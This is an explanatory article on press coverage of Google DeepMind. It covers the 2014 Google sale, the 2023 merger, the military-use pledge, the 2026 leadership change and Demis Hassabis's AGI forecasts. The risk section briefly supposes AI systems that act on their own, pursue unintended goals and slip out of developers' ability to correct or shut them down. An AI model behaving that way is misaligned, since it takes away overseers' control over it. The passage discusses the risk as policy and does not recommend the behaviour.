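# James Titcomb's coverage of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and British AI firms

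## Who is James Titcomb, and why does DeepMind matter to his reporting?

James Titcomb is a technology journalist at The Telegraph, a British daily newspaper. He covers DeepMind, the artificial intelligence laboratory founded in London in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014. He also covers the public statements of its co-founder Demis Hassabis and whether Britain can keep the AI companies it produces. These subjects are hard to separate because DeepMind is the best-known AI company to have started in Britain and has been American-owned for most of its history. Hassabis ran it until August 2026, when he gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman, according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026).

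The laboratory was called DeepMind until April 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain, its own US-based AI research team, to form Google DeepMind. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and builds Gemini, Google's frontier model (a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time).

### Reporting and opinion

The Telegraph keeps much of its journalism behind a paywall, so people without a subscription may read its stories second-hand. Sometimes they find a syndicated copy, which is the full article republished under licence by another outlet, with its byline. Otherwise they rely on another outlet's summary, which is weaker evidence of what the journalist wrote. Summaries tend to omit the attribution, so a quotation from Hassabis can end up as something "The Telegraph says".

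That loss matters because a newspaper prints several kinds of article, and readers can draw different conclusions about the writer from each. Other journalists' coverage of DeepMind provides clear examples, though the opinions in it are theirs, not Titcomb's.

Sandle wrote the Reuters report *UK must have global ambition in AI, DeepMind's Hassabis says* on a day when Google announced upgrades to what it offers in Britain. Sandle led with Hassabis's argument that the country should use its strengths to influence how the rest of the world deploys AI, and mentioned Google's announcement second. Another reporter might have led with the products, or asked a competitor whether a senior Google employee was the right person to advise Britain on the matter. Such choices affect what readers take away, and it is fair to criticise them. But the "must" in the headline is Hassabis's view, and Sandle can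 report it without endorsing it.

A comment piece, by contrast, gives the writer's own opinion. In August 2026 ThePrint, an Indian news site, carried a commentary on the change at the top of Google DeepMind. Its writer says any criticism of Alphabet would be unmerited, because the price it paid for DeepMind bought it the right to run the company as it pleases. A reader who thinks the buyer of a strategically important company takes on wider obligations is disagreeing with the writer rather than with a quoted source.

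Features and profiles can mix reporting with the writer's opinion. In *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, a profile of Hassabis for The Times Magazine, Whipple (2018) described DeepMind as the nearest thing Britain had to an organisation with the ambition of Elon Musk. The article is mostly observation and interview, but this passing comparison is Whipple's own judgement. It shows that he found the company's ambition remarkable, but not whether he thought it wise or minded that Google owned the company.

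Titcomb's articles need to be read in the same way. A news report under his byline that quotes Hassabis on the dangers of AI, or a founder complaining about British investors, is good evidence of what those people said and of what Titcomb and his editors thought worth printing, but poor evidence of what he believes. A consistent pattern over many articles, in the people he quotes or the questions he returns to, would be better evidence of his views, although a pattern can also reflect what a newspaper commissions. Headlines are the weakest evidence, because someone other than the reporter usually writes them at British newspapers.

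### What DeepMind set out to do

Hassabis founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher, and Mustafa Suleyman, whose background was in policy and social projects. Hassabis had been a child chess prodigy and then designed computer games before turning to neuroscience. The three founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human thinking tasks.

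In 2010 it was awkward to talk about AGI in public. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's long article for the magazine 1843, describes Hassabis, then 34, on a conference stage by San Francisco Bay that August, stalling in the middle of his opening sentence before he said "AGI". In a message to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published on the day of the merger, Hassabis recalled that when the company launched, many people had thought general AI was far-fetched and decades away. Whipple gives the company's mission statement as "To solve intelligence and then to use that to solve everything else."

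DeepMind made its name with deep reinforcement learning. A program tries actions in an environment, typically a game, and receives a score. A neural network (a large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers) guides its choices, and training changes those numbers so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely. The program learns its strategy without anyone writing it by hand. This suited DeepMind's goal of general intelligence, because the same training procedure could in principle work for many different tasks.

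This kind of research earned little at first and needed patient investors. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* lists several: Founders Fund, the venture firm Peter Thiel set up; a trust led by Elon Musk; Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype; and the young British entrepreneur Nick D'Aloisio. So much of the London company's funding was American well before Google bought it.

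### The sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. British sources usually put the price at £400 million, as City A.M. and Whipple do. Hodson puts it at $600 million, and Catherine Shu's headline at the time put it at more than $500 million. The figures differ partly because of exchange rates. £400 million was about $660 million at that month's rate of roughly $1.65 to the pound, but the ThePrint commentary uses the 2026 rate and gives $540 million. They also differ partly because they come from press reports of a price Google had not announced. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng* describes the deal as Google's largest European acquisition up to then.

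Hassabis told City A.M. that he was selling because the partnership with Google would "turbo-charge" DeepMind's mission of applying machine learning to some of society's hardest problems. City A.M. described DeepMind as a specialist in deep learning, a branch of AI that could greatly improve speech recognition software. The founders' whole purpose was AGI, but a reader of that description would have thought Google had bought better speech recognition for phones.

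The achievements that made DeepMind famous all came after its acquisition. Timelines' *Timeline of DeepMind* describes the company as relatively unknown before then. In January 2016, *AlphaGo* (Hassabis, 2016) presented a program that played Go, an ancient Chinese board game with simple rules, which Hassabis said people play largely by intuition and feel. Two months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. The Royal Academy of Engineering says experts judged the result to be ten years ahead of its time. AlphaFold followed in 2020. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical building blocks, and biologists previously had to work out these shapes through slow, expensive experiments. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a 2026 review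 of Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, calls the prize his proudest moment to date.

By 2018, according to Whipple, DeepMind employed 700 people, 400 of them with doctorates.

### How an American-owned laboratory became a British concern

Ministers showed little interest in DeepMind's sale. *A Lost Decade?*, Davies's (2024) history of British industrial policy on AI, found that the sale got some attention in the business and technology press, hardly any from political commentators, and no formal statement from the government. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, contains one mention of DeepMind that year, in a July House of Lords debate on scientific research.

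Regret over the acquisition came later. In the web version of his chapter, published by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, Davies quotes the British investor Ian Hogarth, who asked in 2018 whether the government should have blocked the deal. Hogarth also wondered whether Britain might still buy DeepMind back and make it an independent body. In 2023 the government chose him to chair its new taskforce on frontier AI.

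His question is hard to answer because DeepMind developed AlphaGo and AlphaFold with Google's money and computers. Much of what people in Britain regret losing was built after the sale. An independent DeepMind might have done the same work with other backers, or it might have run short of funds and sold to someone else a few years later.

Still, DeepMind's research record is one solid reason for the attachment. Verdict's *UK's over-dependence on Google's DeepMind harms its global AI competitiveness* reports that Paul Nightingale and James W. Phillips measured Britain's share of citations to the 100 leading recent AI papers. The share was 7.84% with DeepMind and 1.86% without it, so a single company accounted for about three quarters of the national total. More broadly, they found that scientific advances depend on a small number of unusual institutions, and that one such institution can match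 or exceed the output of all British universities together.

The figure calls for caution because citations are concentrated in a few celebrated papers, and a laboratory with two or three of them in a sample of 100 will change a country's share considerably. It also supports only part of Verdict's headline. It shows that Britain depends on DeepMind for its standing in AI research, but not whether this dependence harms the country. Showing harm would require evidence that the rest of British AI would be stronger without it, for instance because DeepMind had hired people who would otherwise have built up university departments or new companies.

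DeepMind also matters because of jobs and decisions. The ThePrint commentary doesn't blame Alphabet, but it argues that where a company's executives work matters to the surrounding country. Executives make large decisions there, other well-paid jobs tend to be located nearby, and the concentration of skilled people then attracts more activity. On this view, Britain can keep the King's Cross offices and thousands of hours of excellent research and still lose something when authority moves to California. The argument is plausible, but it concerns effects over many years, and the commentary appeared within weeks of the event that prompted it.

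Hassabis has encouraged the British to think of AI as a national matter. In Sandle's report he credits the country's universities and pool of talent with putting it at the cutting edge, and says it is "more important than ever" for Britain to be at the forefront. His reasons are partly economic, but he also argues that a country that builds the technology has some say in how others use it. The argument is not wrong just because he has an interest in it, but he does head a laboratory that recruits from those universities and whose owner sells AI services in Britain.

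The terms "homegrown" and "sovereign" recur in British coverage of AI. A homegrown AI company is one founded in Britain, whoever owns it now. Sovereign AI means companies, models or computing capacity that a country controls itself. DeepMind is homegrown but has not been sovereign since Google bought it in 2014, so a newspaper can accurately call it both a British success and a British loss.

Ministers were silent in 2014, but in December 2025 the government agreed a partnership with Google DeepMind to apply the laboratory's AI to science, including clean energy and new materials, as Kahn (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*. The government was dealing with the laboratory much as it might deal with a major national research institute, even though it is a subsidiary of Alphabet.

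## How much control did London keep after DeepMind became Google DeepMind?

Google has owned DeepMind since buying it in 2014. Executive authority remained in London far longer, and grew in 2023, before most of it moved to California in 2025 and 2026. Many of the staff still work in London, but they have less say than they once had over what the laboratory builds and who uses it.

### The attempts to win independence

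Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of the sale. According to Hodson, DeepMind would get Google's cash and computing power, operate as a separate entity and keep control. Once it sold all its shares, DeepMind could keep control only by contract. Hodson reported that the two companies signed one, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, before the acquisition. It gave an ethics board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind might build. No such technology existed at the time, and neither company published the board's membership.

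The founders went on to ask for something stronger, a separate legal structure. DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google over it for years, Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021. One of their ideas was a form that nonprofit groups use, which in Britain is usually a company limited by guarantee. Such a company has no shareholders. Its members each promise a small sum if it fails, and they normally take no dividends. The founders reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google ended the talks. Hassabis told staff this in April 2021 and said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work.

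Google had little reason to agree. The founders had already sold their shares, so their only bargaining power was the chance that they and their researchers might leave. Money was another obstacle. According to Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, DeepMind first made a profit in 2020 and earned revenue by selling services to other parts of Alphabet. An independent DeepMind would have relied on its former owner as a customer, and Alphabet would have given up a company whose losses it had covered for years.

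No outside authority had set conditions that the founders could rely on either. *Should we break up Google DeepMind*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that no competition regulator in America, Britain or the European Union examined the 2014 purchase. Merger rules depended mainly on the target's turnover, and DeepMind, a research company with almost no sales, fell below the thresholds.

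### The merger of April 2023

The American AI company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's managers declared a "code red" because they feared for the search business that earned most of the company's money, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, combined DeepMind with the Brain team and put Hassabis in charge of the new unit.

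Hassabis gave his reasons in a note to staff that Google DeepMind published that day. He wanted greater speed, closer collaboration and simpler decision-making, and he wanted to combine the two groups' researchers with Google's computing power. The note does not mention ChatGPT, OpenAI or London. Bloomberg's *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) presented the decision as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. The Next Web, a European technology site, also described it as coming during a turbulent period for Google's AI work. These accounts are compatible with the note, since a company that suddenly wants to move faster usually has a competitor in mind. But someone who read only the note would have missed the urgency, which is the most likely reason Google stopped paying for two separate laboratories.

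Searches found no syndicated copy of a Titcomb report on the merger, the military pledge or the 2026 leadership change, and no other outlet quoting one. The evidence on these events and what they meant for Britain therefore comes from company statements and other journalists' work.

Under the reporting lines set in 2023, Hassabis ran the unit, but the leader of its most important project reported to Sundar Pichai in California. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led the Brain team, now reported to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind research leader who had joined before the sale to Google. Kavukcuoglu also took charge of a new Scientific Board to oversee the unit's research. Eli Collins joined Hassabis's leadership team as vice-president of product, a sign that the laboratory now had products to release. Jeff Dean, who co-founded Google Brain, became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research,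 and The Next Web reported that he answered directly to Pichai. Dean was also to lead the most critical technical projects, beginning with a series of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text and which became Gemini.

Even so, London had gained on paper. ThePrint's *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), the Bloomberg commentary on the later leadership change, calls the unit a "semi-autonomous republic" inside Alphabet and says that an American takeover had turned, internally, into a British one. That is a fair description of the organisation chart, since a founder in north London was directing researchers in California with whom he had previously competed for computers and attention.

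In the merger, DeepMind gave up the separateness that its founders had spent years trying to secure legally. *Should we break up Google DeepMind* argues that the merger compromised the laboratory's independence and reduced competition for AI researchers, and it calls on regulators to review the deal. Regulators would have had little legal basis to act, because competition law mostly concerns changes of ownership and Alphabet already owned both teams. Alphabet's ownership also made Hassabis's position insecure. Pichai had given him authority over Google's AI research and could give it to someone else without asking anyone in Britain.

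### The pledge on military use

Hassabis has said in interviews that Google agreed, as a condition of buying DeepMind, that nobody would use the laboratory's technology for military or intelligence purposes. The contract is private, so outsiders cannot check its wording or tell whether DeepMind could have enforced it. In 2018, after a backlash over a defence contract called Project Maven, Google published AI Principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed that language in February 2025.

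Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, defended the removal in a post on Google's blog. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018, that countries were now competing to lead in it, and that democracies should lead. They concluded that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. They added that Google would keep its work consistent with international law and human rights.

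This is a reasonable case for selling AI to democratic governments, but a much weaker one for dropping the specific exclusions, because a company can supply an army and still refuse to build weapons for it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, took roughly that position by keeping its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products, according to Nolan. Hassabis could fairly reply that this position is expensive, but that would be a commercial argument, and the one he and Manyika published was about democracy.

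The practical consequence came in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon run Gemini on its classified systems for any lawful purpose. Senior DeepMind researchers were among the more than 580 staff who signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, Nolan reported. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June and said the deal was the trigger. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI signed similar agreements.

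The merger had already weakened the 2014 condition, whatever its legal force, because a promise about DeepMind's technology had a clear meaning only while DeepMind had technology of its own. The combined unit developed Gemini with researchers from both DeepMind and Brain, using Google's computers, so it was unclear which parts of Gemini the promise covered.

### The leadership change of August 2026

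On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations from Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google chose not to appoint another chief executive, so Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice-president and reports to Pichai. Business Today (2026) lists his responsibilities as Gemini, frontier AI research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers.

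Staff learned minutes later that Dean was leaving after 27 years, along with several other well-known researchers. He was starting Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, and Alphabet was a founding investor. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5%.

Google presented all this as a success. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which reproduces Pichai's and Hassabis's messages to staff, opens with Pichai describing the company's progress and the Gemini app's more than 950 million monthly users. Hassabis wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". A spokesperson described his new role as expanded.

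Within hours of the announcement, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of Semafor, reported some support for this version in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that the move had been at least a year in the making and that nobody had forced Hassabis out. They said that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive and had been handing the daily work on Gemini to Kavukcuoglu. Such sources are often friendly to the departing executive, and a voluntary exit reflects better on him. Still, their account fits Hassabis's growing interest in Isomorphic Labs.

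Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan, on condition of anonymity, that the change moved power from London to Mountain View and that the laboratory, with no chief executive of its own, was losing some of its independence. One called it a small step in a long-running trend, and another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Pichai also had a motive to intervene, because Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next large model, was months late and Google had lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI in June.

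Some of her interviewees thought Hassabis had let go of Gemini well before August. One engineer had never seen him walk around the Gemini teams' office, and contrasted him with Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who came out of retirement to help with AI. Google's spokesperson replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View.

Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, describes two competing readings of why Hassabis stepped back. His motive matters less to the question of control than it seems. He may well have wanted to go, which would explain why Google needed someone new to run the laboratory, but not why it abolished the post of chief executive or gave the work to someone in California.

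Changes in reporting lines also support the engineers' talk of a trend, and this evidence doesn't depend on anonymous sources. In June 2025 Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, a new position that reported directly to him. Reuters, which saw the memo, said Kavukcuoglu would move from London to California to take the job while remaining DeepMind's chief technology officer under Hassabis. For fourteen months he reported to both Hassabis and Pichai, who was Hassabis's own boss. Pichai removed the line to Hassabis in August 2026.

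In *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers concludes that the August announcement meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. If he is right, London had lost executive authority before the announcement made it official.

Google disputes that power was shifting. Its spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. The statement about who stays in London may be accurate, but it does not address the engineers' complaint, because the person who decides what happens to Gemini and the person he reports to both work in Mountain View. As chair, Hassabis can advise them, but nothing in the announced arrangement lets him overrule either.

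### Who works in London, and who chooses the research

London has kept a firmer hold on the staff. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Google called the city an important hub for its AI talent and ambitions, and no report of the August change describes an order to relocate the laboratory. Nolan's interviewees speak of a "background pressure" towards Mountain View, but her article gives no count of jobs that have moved. The departures it names weaken Google but do not move jobs to California. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic, as did Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold.

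DeepMind's London employees are also protected by British labour law, and some have tried to use it. In May 2026, after the Pentagon deal, a group of them began campaigning for union recognition, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. The two sides soon disagreed over which employees the union should represent.

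If talks fail, a British union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order an employer to recognise the union if enough of the workforce supports it. Pichai cannot block this process. But compulsory recognition covers only bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so even if the union won, researchers would not get a vote on military contracts.

Their influence over the research itself has been declining for longer, starting while Hassabis was still in charge. As a condition of the 2014 sale, Google agreed to shield DeepMind from pressure to make money, according to a Financial Times account quoted in MoneyWeek's *Demis Hassabis*. A former employee told Sifted that the early premise was "you'd only be researching". Alphabet largely kept to this for years, and an independent DeepMind probably could not have sustained its research culture for so long, according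 to the ThePrint commentary. In 2022 the laboratory produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to the search start-up Zeta Alpha.

The arrangement ended with Gemini. MoneyWeek's profile, written when the first version came out, describes Hassabis as dragged from his ivory tower into a commercial battle, although a former colleague it quotes calls him pragmatic and highly competitive. By 2025 Google's business needs were shaping what the laboratory worked on. An engineer told Nolan that the laboratory had neglected AI for writing computer code that summer because Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Coding became a priority when competitors pulled ahead in it. Another engineer said that Google usually responds to a failing project by reorganising it and reallocating computing power. DeepMind has depended on Google for computing power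 since the sale, and training a large model takes so much of it that whoever allocates it largely decides which ideas researchers can test.

Since August, research has been directed from both London and California. Hassabis, in London, oversees scientific applications, drug discovery and long-term strategy. Kavukcuoglu, in California, oversees frontier research and the general-purpose models, which are closer to what Hassabis and his co-founders set out to build in 2010. Hassabis told staff in his August message that he believed AGI was close. If Gemini leads to AGI, Kavukcuoglu will be directing the work.

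## What has Hassabis said about AI risk and AGI, and how was it reported?

By the time Hassabis told staff in August 2026 that AGI was close, he had been estimating its arrival and warning of its risks in interviews for more than three years. His warnings changed little. His estimates stayed near 2030 until 2026, when he began giving earlier dates.

### The dangers he describes

Hassabis usually warns that people may use AI to do harm and that developers may lose control of AI systems that act on their own. He gave both warnings to CNN in June 2025, at the SXSW festival in London. Eadicicco and Stewart reported in *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI* that these dangers troubled him more than job losses did. A week earlier, the head of Anthropic had warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs.

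Misuse and loss of control call for different precautions. A company can limit misuse by controlling who gets access to a model and by training it to refuse requests such as help making a weapon. Those steps do little if the model pursues something its developers never intended. The developers then have to notice the problem and still be able to correct the model or shut it down.

Hassabis again raised the risk of losing control of AI at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where he asked for "robust guardrails", according to Mugglehead's *Google DeepMind CEO warns of peril* (2026). ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026), posted on 28 August, introduces a 15-minute video in which he explains why he worries about AI going rogue. He may have recorded the video earlier, so it is poor evidence of any change in his views after he stepped down as chief executive.

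In May 2023 Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The statement described reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed it. It gives no probability and proposes no policy, so someone could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely. Hassabis has declined to estimate the probability himself. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that the risk was above zero and probably not negligible, and that a figure would suggest a precision nobody has.

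### Why he doubts a pause, and what he wants instead

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. That June, Hassabis told WIRED that a pause would be very hard to enforce worldwide, and that the possible benefits for health and the climate made the work worth continuing.

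The argument about enforcement depends on competition, because a laboratory that stops alone gives up its lead and someone else builds the dangerous model anyway. Hassabis applied similar reasoning to regulation at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He told Axios (2025) that racing makes AI harder to keep safe and that rules work only when most nations agree to them. He thought such agreement would be very difficult to get and compared the problem to climate change.

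Hassabis does not oppose a pause in principle. When Bloomberg asked him at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support one if every other company and country joined, he said he thought so. His remaining objection is practical and may have a practical solution. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in very large data centres, which governments could monitor more easily than most software. America and China would still have to agree on inspections, and Hassabis has good reason to doubt that they will soon.

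In 2023 Hassabis called for urgent research into evaluations that measure what a new model can do and how controllable it is. That October he told The Guardian that international oversight might start with a scientific panel like the one that reports on climate change. A shared research centre for AI safety, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, would come later. Perhaps one day there would also be a body that audits AI much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and it would be the only one of the three with any power over a company that refused to cooperate.

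His tone was more urgent by the summer of 2026. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that he told an audience there in June he feared a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories. He wanted "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed" enough to keep up with the technology. In July he called for "urgent action" in the "precious window before AGI arrives", as quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*.

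In October 2026, though, Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal that laws written before anyone properly understands AI will almost certainly be the wrong ones, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. The Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) summarised the interview in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

These positions are compatible if he wants urgent action on testing and technical standards, which experts can revise quickly, rather than on statutes. But he told the same interviewer to expect AGI in two to three years, and major legislation often takes about that long to pass and come into force. If a government followed his advice to wait until it understood the technology, AGI could easily arrive before its laws took effect.

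### What he means by AGI, and what was missing

Hassabis sets a high standard for AGI. Acumen, a South African business magazine, quotes his definition as "a system capable of performing almost any cognitive task that humans can". He refers to human abilities because the brain is the only proven example of general intelligence. In the October 2026 interview, he spoke of a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. A system with one persistent weakness could meet the first definition but not the second, so the wording may matter a good deal when companies start claiming to have built AGI.

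He has also proposed what Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in about 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Very few physicists would pass, so the test requires more than ordinary human ability. It would also be difficult to run, because developers would have to remove every trace of later physics from the training data, and the surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what current models learn from.

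In an early 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Hassabis said AGI should not become a marketing term, although he had a commercial reason to prefer a looser standard, which could have let Google claim AGI sooner. He also said that nobody had yet solved continual learning.

Continual learning means that a system keeps learning as it is used. In current models, the numbers set in training normally stay fixed until developers retrain the model. A model can use what a person tells it during a conversation, but only while it fits in the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Hassabis also wanted better memory and more efficient use of that window. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a forum post collecting his remarks, also lists world models, which are internal representations of how the physical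 world behaves. A system could use them to predict the results of its actions.

According to an unofficial transcript on the site Versolexis, Hassabis said on Google DeepMind's podcast that he expected AGI to need both innovation and scaling, which means using more computing power and data. He said the laboratory divided its effort equally between the two. In another transcript on Versolexis, he told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that the returns from scaling were still substantial, though smaller than at the start.

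Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported in May that Hassabis increasingly believed the industry had found the right technical path. But 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), a French report on the October interview, says Google DeepMind still had several technical limitations to overcome.

### Did the forecast move, or did time pass?

The table converts each of Hassabis's estimates into calendar years, because "five years" in 2025 and "four years" in 2026 are the same forecast.

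| Date | Where | What he said | Form | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Wall Street Journal festival | A few years, maybe within a decade | Loose range | By 2033 |
| March 2025 | CNBC | Five to ten years | Range | 2030 to 2035 |
| July 2025 | Lex Fridman's podcast | 50% chance within five years | Probability and date | Even odds by 2030 |
| January 2026 | Davos | 50% chance by the end of the decade | Probability and date | Even odds by 2030 |
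| April 2026 | Interview | Very likely within five years | Verbal probability and limit | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | Axios | Four years or sooner | Approximate limit | By about 2030 |
| June 2026 | Stanford | Three to five years, give or take one | Range with margin | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal | Two to three years | Range | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, reported the earliest of these forecasts, which was vague enough to cover almost all the later ones. The forecast date did not change between mid-2025 and January 2026. A date around 2030 also matches what Hassabis has said he expected in 2010, when he and his co-founders thought they were starting a project of about twenty years.

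In the April estimate, which comes from The Paper, Hassabis expressed more confidence but did not give an earlier date, since "very likely" is stronger than even odds. His dates did change between June and October, when the near end of the range moved about eight months earlier and the far end about twenty. This was less of a departure than the headlines suggested, because the one-year margin he gave at Stanford already allowed for mid-2028.

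Hassabis did not attach a probability to his October estimate of "two to three years". It might be his best guess, with even odds that AGI arrives later, or a forecast he is highly confident in. It is therefore unclear how far the date by which he gives AGI a 50% chance has moved from 2030.

His reasons for the change are also unclear. The Paper attributes it partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and planned to apply for its first clinical trial by the end of the year. Such progress is weak evidence for AGI, because a system that predicts how drug molecules bind to proteins can become far more accurate without getting better at the other things people do.

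### How the press reported him

As with the merger and the leadership change, searches found no syndicated copy of a Titcomb report on these warnings or forecasts, and no other outlet quoting one. Comparing another journalist's report with its source can still show what to look for in Titcomb's.

*Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) is an article on the technology site Futurism about an interview Hassabis gave to WIRED. In the full headline, this starts in five years. In WIRED, Hassabis began with "If everything goes well" and described AGI curing diseases and finding new sources of energy. If all that happened, he said, there should be an era of human flourishing in which people travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy. He added, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030."

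Futurism's headline included the galaxy and the date but left out both conditions. The word "that" could refer to the whole era of flourishing or only to space travel, and Futurism chose the stranger reading. But Hassabis did mention the galaxy and 2030 in consecutive sentences, and he has given enough interviews to know which phrase an editor would choose. Futurism also tagged the article "AI hype", which is the site's own judgement.

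Headlines can add certainty as well as remove conditions. In April 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a paper on AGI safety. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, is more certain than the article, which says only that AGI "could" arrive by then. TechRadar's headline on Hassabis's July 2026 appeal for safeguards adds that it is all "starting to feel a bit Skynet", a reference to the murderous computer system in the Terminator films. The joke makes his appeal easier to dismiss.

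Reports of the October interview differ in their details. 24matins put the early end of the range, 2028, in its headline and mentioned 2029 in the text. A one-line summary on a republished copy of the Chinese article says AGI may appear within two years and that computing power is still the bottleneck. Hassabis had said two to three years, and the article dates his remark about computing power to April. The article also calls him Google DeepMind's chief executive, a post he had left in August. All these reports draw on one interview, so they are a single piece of evidence about his views.

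### The conflict of interest

Critics object that Hassabis profits from the technology he warns about. A warning that AI could threaten humanity also advertises how powerful the technology is, and a forecast that AGI is near helps a company recruit researchers and justify spending on data centres. At Google's annual developer conference, where the company promotes its products, he said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", meaning the approach to a period of runaway technological change.

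The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026), a hostile review of Mallaby's biography, asks whether AGI is a deception and why Hassabis is selling it. It describes AGI as a hypothetical computer that is "infinitely wise". Hassabis's definition requires only human abilities, a much smaller claim, so part of the review's scorn does not apply to him. But DeepMind did invite that scorn by promising to solve intelligence and then "everything else".

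The charge of insincerity fits poorly with Hassabis's history. He was pursuing AGI in 2010, when the subject was embarrassing and attracted little money. He told Axios (2024) that he had been thinking about AI for decades and that its importance had always been obvious to him. But he could be sincere and still have a conflict of interest. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* traces the conflict to computing power. Building AGI takes more computing power than almost anyone but the technology giants owns, which gives Google leverage over Hassabis because AGI is his life's goal. TIME asked him in 2025 whether he had compromised on DeepMind's military pledge for that reason. He denied it, saying that the world had become more dangerous and repeating the appeal to democratic values he had made with Manyika.

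His broader reply is that he would have preferred to develop AI more slowly. He told The Guardian in August 2025 that, given the choice, "we would have left it in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold. On this account, competitors set the pace, and a cautious laboratory does more good as one of the leaders than by staying out. In October 2026 he added that warning about AI without offering workable solutions was not enough, and that he spent a lot of time thinking about them.

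The problem with this reply is that every leading laboratory can say it would slow down if the others did, and together they produce the race Hassabis complains of. Outsiders cannot check how he weighs safety against Google's need for a product, so his good intentions do not settle the matter. Independent inspectors could do so, and he deserves credit for proposing them in 2023, but no international body yet has the power to audit Google's models.

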